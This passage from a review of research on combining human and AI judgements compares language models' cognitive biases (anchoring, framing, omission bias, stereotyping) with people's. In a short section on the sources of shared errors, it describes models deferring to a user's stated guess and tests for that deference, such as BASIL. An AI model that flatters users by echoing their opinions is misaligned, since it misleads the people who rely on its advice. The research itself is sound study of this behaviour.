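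The last row of the first table is that case. The judges disagree on 6% of questions, the more confident one is then right 54% of the time, and the pair is right 80.2% of the time. The gain is tiny, but the theorem rules out any gain. The error seems to lie in the last step of the proof. Guo and colleagues correctly argue that following the more confident judge becomes no better than tossing a coin as the correlation approaches 1, but they conclude that this has already happened at the threshold, although for equal judges it happens only at 1.

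The paper also contradicts itself about accuracy. If the threshold roughly equals the judges' accuracy, it rises as they improve, and two 99% accurate judges could gain at almost any error correlation. Yet Guo and colleagues write that better judges find it harder to gain, and that near-perfect judges can gain only if their errors are almost uncorrelated. Their more detailed formula puts the threshold at a²/(1 - a) for two judges of accuracy a. This is above 1, the highest possible correlation, once accuracy exceeds about 62%, and it reaches 3.2 at 80%. They say the formula is exact only for judges close to 50% accuracy, but they illustrate the theorem with judges who are right 75% or 80% of the time.

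Their formula for the pair's accuracy is also wrong. It gives 75% for two independent judges who are both guessing, when the true figure is 50%. For two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, it gives about 98%, but the best possible accuracy is 88.3%.

A weaker version of the theorem holds for judges of unequal skill. When the signal correlation equals dH/dM, no rule beats the better judge. Above that point, a rule can do so only if it treats the weaker judge's answer as evidence against that answer. Measured between their marks, the correlation at this point is about 0.39 for a 70% person with an 80% model, and 0.21 with a 90% model. The limit depends mainly on the gap in skill between the judges, and high skill doesn't create a limit if both share it.

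Guo and colleagues' data are more useful than their proof. They formed 4,000 pairs of one person and one network, using the same photographs as Steyvers and colleagues. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3 points (95% confidence interval -0.2 to 0.8). This is compatible with both no gain and the 0.2 points in the first table, and it supports the practical point that strongly correlated errors leave almost nothing to gain.

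Guo and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy (0.91 on a second set of images). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a team's accuracy depends mostly on how accurate its members are, so almost any sensible formula would predict it fairly well. Their predictions missed by 2.1 points on average, which is half the typical gain.

The theorem affects how to explain the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when they collected experiments on people working with AI. Guo and colleagues suggest that most person-AI pairs are above the threshold, because of shared training data, similar habits of thought or correlated biases. Kong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. In their model, the best combination is strictly better than either judge unless the AI's evidence already contains the person's, so any losses must come from how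 people use the advice.

The calculations here support Kong and colleagues on that point. Correlated errors can reduce the gain from combining to zero, but they can't make a well-combined pair worse than its better member. Shared errors could still contribute to such a loss indirectly, by making the right combination harder to find for a manager who has just started using a chatbot and doesn't know how good it is.

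### When the person doesn't know how good the model is

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* studies this problem, mainly for numerical estimates. The person knows how good their own judgement is and can see how closely the model's answers follow theirs, because they can easily ask it many questions. Finding out the truth is harder. A scientist can ask for forecasts of a thousand experiments but run only a few, and the manager can ask the chatbot about any number of jobs but rarely learns what the right salary was. The paper therefore looks for a rule that uses the model's answer and does at least as well as the person alone for *every* quality of model that the person considers possible.

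The rule splits the chatbot's answer into the part that the manager's own estimate would have predicted and a remainder. The manager then adds a fraction of the remainder to their own estimate. This lowers the squared error if the remainder tends to move in the same direction as the truth and the fraction is small enough. If the remainder tends to move against the truth, adding any of it raises the error, so the manager has to be sure of its direction.

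Expressed in correlations between answers (not errors), the manager can be sure when

lowest possible correlation of model with truth > correlation of model with person × correlation of person with truth

Suppose the manager's estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the right salaries and 0.9 with the chatbot's answers. Moving towards the chatbot's answers is safe only if they have a correlation of more than 0.72 with the right salaries. If that correlation might be 0.6, moving towards them might make the estimate worse, even though a correlation of 0.6 would make the chatbot quite informative for someone with no opinion of their own.

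If the chatbot's answers have a correlation of only 0.5 with the manager's, the bar for the chatbot's correlation with the right salaries falls to 0.4. A manager who is sure that this correlation is at least 0.6 can then guarantee a 15% cut in squared error. If right salaries have a spread of $20,000, the manager's typical error would fall from $12,000 to about $11,100.

The difficulty comes from not knowing how accurate the chatbot is. If the manager in the first case knew that the chatbot's correlation with the truth was 0.6, they could gain by moving their estimate away from its answer, and if they knew it was 0.8, they could gain by moving towards it. The answer would be useless only if the correlation were exactly 0.72. A manager who thinks it could be either 0.6 or 0.8 can't tell which way to move, so the only safe choice is to ignore the chatbot.

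The paper proves that a gain is guaranteed if the model's answers track the truth by at least some known minimum, however small, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. Two judges can agree because they are both close to the truth or because they make the same mistakes, so if they don't make the same mistakes, their agreement is evidence that the model is accurate. When the chatbot's answers have a correlation of 0.5 with the manager's and the two don't share errors, the chatbot's correlation with the truth must be at least 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which is well above the bar of 0.4. When the correlation between their answers is 0.9, the same division gives more than 1, which is impossible, so the manager and the chatbot must share errors.

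Positively correlated errors don't rule out a guarantee, but they make it harder to get. Here the paper works with covariance, which is a correlation multiplied by the spreads of the two quantities. The largest possible covariance between the two judges' errors must be smaller than

lowest possible covariance of model with truth × share of the person's variation that is noise

The noise share is 36% (1 - 0.8²) for a manager whose estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, and about 10% for one at 0.95. The guarantee therefore fails at a much lower level of shared error for skilled people than for unskilled ones. The paper interprets this as a step towards automation, because when errors are shared, the main reason to listen to the model is that the person's judgment is weak. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's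 signal was noisier than the model's.

The results also extend to some yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project that succeeds only if its quality exceeds a threshold. A favorable opinion from the model can raise the project's expected quality but lower its chance of success. This can happen when the project was already unlikely to succeed. Its chance then depended on its quality being very uncertain, and the model's opinion reduces that uncertainty. The paper therefore uses a more cautious rule, in which the person overrides their own decision only when even the most pessimistic reading of the model's answer justifies it. Under the same conditions as before, following this rule never does worse on average than deciding alone.

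For numerical estimates, the guarantee holds even without normal distributions if the model's answers always rise with the truth at some minimum rate and its average error doesn't rise as the person's does. The second condition is the harder one to meet, because the paper found that people's and models' errors are positively correlated.

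## Which human biases do language models show?

An error correlation doesn't measure constant bias, so the manager can't use it to find out whether a chatbot's salary figures tend to be too low. The manager needs the model's *bias profile* for that, which is a list of its biases with the direction and size of each. A model may lack a human bias, share it or show it more strongly than people do, and it may have biases that people don't.

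These four cases affect the value of a second opinion differently. For the manager whose estimates are $20,000 too low on average, averaging with the model's estimates helped only slightly when the model shared the bias and much more when it didn't. If the model enlarges the bias and its estimates are $30,000 too low on average, averaging raises the manager's squared error from 500 to 675 (with the same spreads and independent noise as before). Averaging can also hurt an unbiased manager, whose squared error rises from 100 to 150 if the model's estimates are $20,000 too low on average. A model may also lean the opposite way from people, so that the two biases cancel.

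Sorting biases into these cases requires results from both people and models, preferably on the same questions, but some of the largest tests include only models.

### Tests without people

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios covering eight biases. They varied the details and the amount of background, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. In one example, the choice is between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The biased answer is the second surgeon, whose mortality rate is higher, at 17%.

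On average, the models gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Individual models differed a lot. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer to 74% of the framing questions, while the larger Phi-4 did so for 18%. Giving the models more background usually reduced bias, but it made them more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to their character instead of their circumstances.

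These percentages don't show whether the models are more biased than people, because no people answered the questions. They are also hard to interpret by themselves, because someone who chose between the two surgeons by tossing a coin would give the biased answer half the time without being influenced by the wording.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, avoided the coin-toss problem by using pairs of questions. In one pair, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. The first version asks only for the share, while the second first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. If the answers to the two versions differ consistently, the added number must be the reason. They ran 30,000 tests like this on 20 models and found each of 30 biases in at least some of the models. But they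 didn't test people either, so their results don't show which of the four cases each bias belongs to.

### Anchoring

Researchers have used the same measure of anchoring, the *anchoring index*, on both people and models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They asked each model 60 such questions, each up to 100 times with a high number and equally often with a low one. The index is the gap between the two median answers divided by the gap between the two numbers. An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the numbers did. Huang and colleagues cite studies of people that found an index of about 0.4 to 0.6.

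They also asked 40 questions after mentioning an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. They counted a question as anchored only if the change in answers was statistically significant and fairly large. The table shows six of their eleven models. The last two are *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

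| Model | Anchoring index | Questions anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 15% |

Small models anchor about as much as people, and larger ones somewhat less. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions. The anchoring index also does not account for direction, so a model whose answers move away from the anchor still scores as anchored.

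Whether a model anchors also depends on whether it can answer the question from memory. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models couldn't answer that way. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used a version of Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries, and the models barely reacted to the anchor. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of its answers. No model can recall the right salary for a particular hire, so the manager's question is more like the one about fjords than the one about African countries.

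The most recent test had the same result for anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' question pairs to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each bias is scored from -1 to 1, and a positive score means the answers shift in the same direction as people's. Anchoring averaged +0.16, a shift of 16 percentage points on a question with answers from 0% to 100%, and was positive in every model. The standardised effect was very large (d = 1.89), but it is based on only five questions.

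Kraishan also switched reasoning on and off within GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Huang and colleagues had found that reasoning models were among the least anchored, but they compared different models, so size or training could explain their result. Kraishan's comparison is cleaner, but neither model reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, so much longer reasoning might still help.

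In one case, a model enlarged a bias that psychologists often explain by anchoring. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. Suppose a newspaper costs $3 and sells for $12, and any demand from 1 to 300 copies is equally likely. The seller should keep adding copies until the chance of selling the next one falls to 25%, which means ordering 225. People tend to order too few, between the average demand of 150 and the best order of 225. When the profit on each copy is small, they tend to order too many.

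Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to three models over many rounds and compared their orders with published results from people. All three made the same two mistakes. GPT-4 strayed from the best order by up to 70% more than people did, while the cheaper GPT-4o came close to it. The models also overreacted to the latest round's demand more than people do. GPT-4's advice could therefore worsen the order of a shopkeeper who already orders too little, while GPT-4o's might correct it.

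### Preferences and beliefs

Liu and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 18 biases, in which GPT-4 was more accurate on questions with an objective answer but had stronger human-like biases on questions of preference. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found the same pattern in a wider set of models.

Researchers asked twelve language models released in 2023 and 2024 the same 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten were *belief* questions, which probability or statistics can answer, such as how far to trust a small sample. Six were *preference* questions, which ask what somebody would choose. One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, they receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss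 of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

Bini and colleagues called an answer human-like if it was irrational in the same way as most people's answers in the original experiments. The table shows the largest model from each of four companies.

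| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Both tendencies grew as the models improved. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions rationally, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On the preference questions, Claude 2 was human-like on one, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 3 Opus on four. (Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points.)

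The improvement on beliefs was only partial in a forecasting task. The models saw a chart of a number that fluctuated at random around a stable level, and predicted its next values. People usually expect recent highs and lows to last longer than they do. The small models made this mistake when predicting the next value, and the large ones mostly didn't. The large models did make it when predicting five steps ahead.

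Bini and colleagues did not test people themselves, so the human-like answers they found in models could reflect a bias as large as people's or a larger one. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the share of people who chose the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. A model that always gave the majority's answer would show a difference of 100 points, twice the human framing effect.

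Tests of newer models suggest that the belief half of the pattern has held up better than the preference half. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The models split into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's. For leading conversational models, which answer without reasoning at length first, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed mainly in their later training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning caused the split.

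Neither group's choices were much like people's. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people's choices, at 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the payoff-maximising agent, but this is weak evidence about people in general, because the researchers based their gambles on classic questions that people tend to answer irrationally.

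Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds of a gamble with a list of 20 or 100 past results. The leading models then chose more like people. The change was large for conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models. This matters for advice because a manager usually knows how a few past hires turned out but not the exact odds.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, likewise found that turning on reasoning moved models from several families towards the higher average payoff. They looked most closely at one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, and compared it with published findings about people. Unlike people, it treated probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little *loss aversion*, which is giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Like people, it preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, but strongly,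 and Tak and colleagues describe the models' preference as nearly complete. They also found a reversed *endowment effect*. People typically ask for more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and the models did the opposite.

Zhang and Ma's study covers more biases and uses a proper human sample. They gave models a real person's earlier survey answers and asked them to answer new questions as that person would. They then checked which of 16 effects found in the human sample also appeared in the models' answers. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced 5 effects, two other models reproduced 6 each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced 7 each, and the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash are both recent, so release date alone doesn't predict how human-like a model is.

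Many of the missing effects were errors about probability. One task asks for repeated predictions of an outcome, such as the color of a light that is red 70% of the time and green the rest. Always predicting red is right 70% of the time, while predicting red on 70% of the trials and green on the rest is right only 58% of the time. All of the models always chose the more likely outcome, but only 30% of the people did. On the *sunk cost* question, which tests whether people continue with something because they have already paid for it, every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash leaned the opposite way from people.

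The models in this study were told to imitate a person, which should make human biases more likely to appear than in ordinary advice. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models tried to reproduce the biased choices people made in an experiment. The conversational GPT-4.1 came closest, and the newer GPT-5 did worst.

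Current evidence suggests that stronger models show fewer human biases on belief questions. A manager who misjudges a probability can expect some help from them, at least when the question states the relevant numbers. On preference questions, conversational models remain inconsistent, though not in quite the way people are, while reasoning models choose the higher payoff.

Recommending the option with the higher average payoff may not be better advice. Tak and colleagues compare a guaranteed $5 with a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, but a person who needs $5 for a bus home makes no mistake by choosing the guaranteed money. Reversing the choice when only the wording changes would be a mistake. A model that always recommends the gamble avoids that mistake but may still give poor advice to someone with good reasons to avoid risk. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are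 not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related argument that mental shortcuts often serve people well, so someone has to decide which biases a model should not have.

### When the wording changes the advice

Ge and colleagues tested the framing effect by stating the same gambles as gains and as losses. The wording hardly affected the reasoning models, but it affected the conversational models considerably more than it affected people. In the fourfold sorting, reasoning models therefore lack this bias and conversational models enlarge it. Zhang and Ma's results are partly consistent with this, since none of the DeepSeek models they tested showed the framing effect.

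These questions all had a clear structure, and many gave the odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested questions closer to what people ask chatbots. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal problems in which somebody is considering a risky step, such as a treatment or an investment. Each scenario had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, which the prompt stated either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

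The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%). Almost all of the changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 of 6,644 comparisons, was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%).

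GPT-4o-mini changed 63% of its recommendations when the wording changed, compared with 33% for GPT-5 and 22% for Qwen3-VL. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the same step 0.29 points riskier on average when the wording described failure instead of success. This difference was largest (0.54) when the chance of success was 20%. Random variation doesn't explain the effect, because in a smaller test with repeated questions, answers to different wordings disagreed much more often than answers to the same wording.

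People also tend to judge an option less favourably when they read its failure rate instead of its success rate, so the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's judgements do. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of the models' answers, and these raters also saw more risk in the answers to the failure wording. But the study did not ask people to make the decisions themselves, so we can't tell whether the models' bias is weaker than people's, stronger or about the same.

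Kraishan's test seems to contradict both studies. All seven models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected of people, with an average framing score of -0.34. If that holds, models and people could correct each other's framing bias. But the test had only five framing questions, and Kraishan took the human direction from earlier literature without giving the questions to people. If people don't show the expected effect on those five questions, the models' shift isn't a reversal of the human bias.

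The disagreement probably comes mostly from the type of question. When a gamble has stated odds and payoffs, a reasoning model can calculate an answer that doesn't depend on the wording. No formula determines how cautious to be about a lawsuit with a 40% chance of success, and even GPT-5 changed its recommendation in a third of such cases. The manager may likewise get more cautious advice about holding out for a candidate if the question mentions a 60% chance of refusal rather than a 40% chance of acceptance.

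### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Among the evidence that language models enlarge human biases, research on moral advice compares models with people most directly. *Omission bias* is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would lead to a better result. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people in a series of experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

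In the first experiment, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same 22 problems as a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. They also recommended the unselfish choice more often in the group problems.

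The second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The models leaned towards "no" in both cases. For instance, a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", which is contradictory advice. People's answers stayed fairly stable, so only the models had this bias, whereas omission bias was a human bias that the models enlarged. A third experiment found both biases again in everyday problems from a Reddit forum. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception to the preference for "no".

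The effect of the chatbot's preference for "no" depends on how the manager phrases the question. If the manager asks "Should I raise the offer?" for one candidate and "Should I stay at $60,000?" for the next, the preference pushes the offers in different directions, and across many hires it acts like noise. If the manager always asks whether to raise the offer, the preference consistently favours low offers, and the manager already errs in that direction.

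Newer models may not have the omission bias, at least not on every question. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever saves several people from a runaway trolley but kills one other person. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of 1,000 requests, and the small reasoning model o1-mini did so in 99.2%. When the only way to save the people was to push a man off a footbridge, the figures were 0% and 40.1%. The study had no human participants, and the trolley problem is so famous that a model may be repeating an answer from its training text.

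Zhang and Ma also found much less omission bias in models than in people. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in their question, while the models with reported refusal rates refused it in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases. The apparent inconsistency with the result for moral dilemmas may arise because public health authorities have published a great deal of advice in favour of vaccination, while there is no comparable consensus on whether to report a colleague. Whether models show omission bias therefore seems to depend on the question.

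Some biases that only models have come from the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people on moral questions are untenable. Ge and colleagues found that the order of two gambles strongly affected the conversational models' choices, while people were much less sensitive to it. These effects can be mistaken for human-like biases. For example, if a test always lists the biased option first, a model that favours the first option will appear to share the human bias.

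### What counts as a stereotype error

For the other biases, the unbiased answer is usually clear. An irrelevant number should not change an estimate, and rewording a choice should not change the decision. Stereotyping is harder to score because a belief about a group can be true on average, and using even a true belief can be unfair to an individual.

A test can record a sensible guess as biased, as one of Knipper and colleagues' examples shows. One of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other wears dress trousers and a shirt, and the model is asked which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress trousers as a stereotype, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothing is evidence about a person's job. If electricians are ten times as likely as therapists to wear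 overalls, and both are equally likely to wear dress trousers, then the person in dress trousers is the therapist 91% of the time. They found especially high bias rates for questions of this type, and some of that measured bias may be correct inference.

Researchers who test a model for stereotyping need to state what they compare its answers with. One benchmark is the real figure. Nearly nine in ten American nurses are women, so a model that puts the share at 99% exaggerates it, and one that puts it at 70% underestimates it. Another benchmark is what people believe, which shows whether a model repeats a common stereotype but not whether the stereotype is accurate. If people also guess 99%, the first model shares their error. If they guess 80%, they and the second model both guess too low, but the model's error is larger.

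A third benchmark is equal treatment. Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent professors identical applications, so any difference between the salaries they proposed for the man and the woman was an error, whatever women earn on average elsewhere. The same applies to the chatbots that suggested lower opening figures to women than to men. Women do earn less on average in the United States, so a model could meet the first benchmark by accurately predicting a typical woman's pay, and that accuracy could lead it to give bad advice to a woman who is as well qualified as the man she is competing with.

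In a direct comparison, people's and models' associations with groups overlapped only partly. Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three small or mid-sized models produced in response to a prompt word. One of their three lists of prompt words came from a theory that people stereotype groups mainly by warmth and competence. Fewer than half of the words in the combined networks appeared in both the human and the model answers, though the words formed similar clusters more often than expected by chance. Word associations have no correct answers, so the result shows similarity to people but not how often people and models make the same errors.

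The direction of a model's group bias also varies with the task. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced ethical dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or gender. All nine showed significant biases, and the open-source models more strongly favoured marginalised groups. The paper reported no comparison with human choices. The salary advice, by contrast, went against women, so the direction of a model's bias in one of these tests can't be inferred from the other.

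### Equal bias on different cases

Even when people and models answer the same questions, studies usually report averages, which don't show whether both make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose the manager and the chatbot each give a biased answer to 40 out of 100 questions. If they are the same 40 questions, neither can correct the other. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 16 questions. If the chatbot is wrong only where the manager is right, at least one of them is right on every question. In all three cases, the average bias rate is 40% for both.

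In Zhang and Ma's data, language models often captured how a group of people answered without capturing which members gave which answers. Across 17 tasks, the models' imitations of particular people had an average accuracy of 68% to 72%. But on single questions, the correlation between people's answers and their imitations' answers was mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was no better than random answers would produce. A chatbot that anchors as much as the average person may therefore anchor more or less than this manager does, and on different hires.

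## Where do the shared errors come from?

If the manager and the chatbot both arrive at $70,000 when the right salary is $80,000, the shared error could have at least four sources. The chatbot may have learned low figures from what people write about pay, or from the people who rated its answers. Both may have relied on the same out-of-date salary survey. The manager may have typed "I was thinking of $70,000" into the question. Or the job may be so unusual that anyone would struggle to set a salary for it.

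The two answers look the same in all four cases, but each cause predicts something different about when the shared error should disappear.

| Cause | What should remove the shared error | Whose errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and ratings used in training | A model with different training | Those of people in general |
| The same case materials | Other materials for the model | Those of anybody who reads the materials |
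| The user's wording or first guess | The same question without it | Those of this user |
| A case that is hard for any judge | Better evidence about the case | Those of anybody who lacks that evidence |

The last column suggests a test, which is to put different guesses into the same question and see whether the answer changes. A chatbot that learned low figures in training will give every manager a low figure, while one that follows the user will give a high figure to a manager who guesses high. *BASIL* (2025) uses a finer version, which asks a model for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's own. A model that treats opinions purely as evidence should respond about equally to the third party's and the user's, so an extra shift towards the user suggests deference.

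### Before and after tuning

A *base model* has completed only the first stage of training, on text. Developers then *tune* it, usually first with *instruction tuning* (training on examples of requests with good answers) and then with people's ratings. Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned versions to see at which stage a bias appears.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested three biases in *Instructed to Bias*. The first was the *certainty effect*. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice only divides both chances by four. The second was *belief bias*, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" sounds right, but the conclusion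 doesn't follow. The third was the *decoy effect*, in which people change their preference between two products when a third, clearly worse one is added.

Their scores run from -1 to 1, like Kraishan's, and a positive score again means a shift in the human direction.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias on invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | Text only | 0.00 | 0.04 |
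| DaVinci-002 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Plus human ratings | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Text only | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Plus instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| T5 | Text only | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The tuned models were more biased in every family. The decoy effect was less regular, and it fell after tuning in some comparisons. OpenAI did not publish the details of its three models, so they may differ in more than their tuning.

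A base model may show little bias only because it can't do the task. On the decoy questions, DaVinci almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were. On the logic questions, OpenAI's models became more accurate and more biased at the same time. A model has to follow an argument to some extent before a believable conclusion can mislead it, so tuning might create a bias or bring out one the base model already had. Itzhak and colleagues left open which of these happens.

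*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a model's biases come from the first stage of training or from the data used to tune it afterwards. The study took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. It did this three times with different random seeds, because chance in training also changes bias scores, and then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If the tuning data causes the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar bias profiles. If the first stage of training causes them, models that share a base should be more alike.

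Models that shared a base were more alike than models that shared tuning data. The researchers measured this with the *silhouette score*, which runs from -1 to 1 and is higher when items fall into clearer groups. The score was 0.10 for models grouped by base, 0.03 for models grouped by tuning data and 0.01 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. But 0.10 is low, so the groups overlapped heavily.

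The experiment also doesn't show that human text gives models human biases. OLMo and T5 both learned from human text, yet after their usual tuning T5 showed the certainty effect (0.17) and OLMo showed the reverse (-0.13). After the swap, most models kept leaning the same way as their base model. The first stage of training seems to strongly influence which way a model leans, but that may not be the way people lean. The two base models also differ in architecture, so the text may not explain the whole difference.

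### Does human feedback make preferences more human-like?

The swap covered only instruction tuning, so it doesn't show what effect human ratings have. Bini and colleagues found that larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions. They conjecture that human feedback is part of the reason, since a model could pick up people's inconsistent preferences from the ratings. They did not test this, and the models they compared differed in size and training data as well as in feedback.

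The rise in the certainty effect from 0.24 to 0.67 between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 fits the conjecture, but it is one comparison between two old models. A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It collected the results of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the answers that individual people had chosen. Base models predicted these answers better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The differences were small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning), but they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in the later Qwen3.5.

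Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with tuned versions of the same models and found that which version predicts people's choices better depends on the decision. In games that lasted several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money, the base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. For single choices between two lotteries, the tuned models did better by a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Bini and colleagues' preference questions are closer to the lotteries, so this result gives their conjecture some support. However, Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that people's choices in simple settings are closer to what theory recommends, and that tuning moves models towards the same recommendations. If so, the tuned models predict lottery choices better because people are more rational there, not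 because the models copy people's biases.

None of these studies separates the effect of human ratings from the rest of tuning in a current model, so the conjecture remains untested. The evidence is better that ratings pass on a different human bias, a dislike of answers that express uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces the overconfidence of language models to this dislike among raters. Overconfidence could make a model's advice more persuasive than it should be, even when the model's errors differ from the user's.

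### Copying what people are reported to do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B adopt a preference that they read about, running 100 separate sessions for each version of each experiment.

In the first study, the models read that a country has two currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Half of the sessions had the names reversed. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, and a sure amount in one of the currencies. When the sure amount was 10, the model took it in the currency people preferred but not in the other one in 37.5% of the sessions. When it was 5, half the lottery's value, the model did the same in 17% of the sessions. This isn't necessarily irrational, since people might have an unknown reason to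 prefer one currency.

The second study removed that justification by telling the models that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anybody would choose the 12 if the currencies are worth the same, so the choice doesn't show which one people prefer. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as in the first study, and in every session GPT-4o explained the choices as a preference for Tenits. However, the prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which hints at a preference. A person might have drawn the same conclusion, but the study did not test any people.

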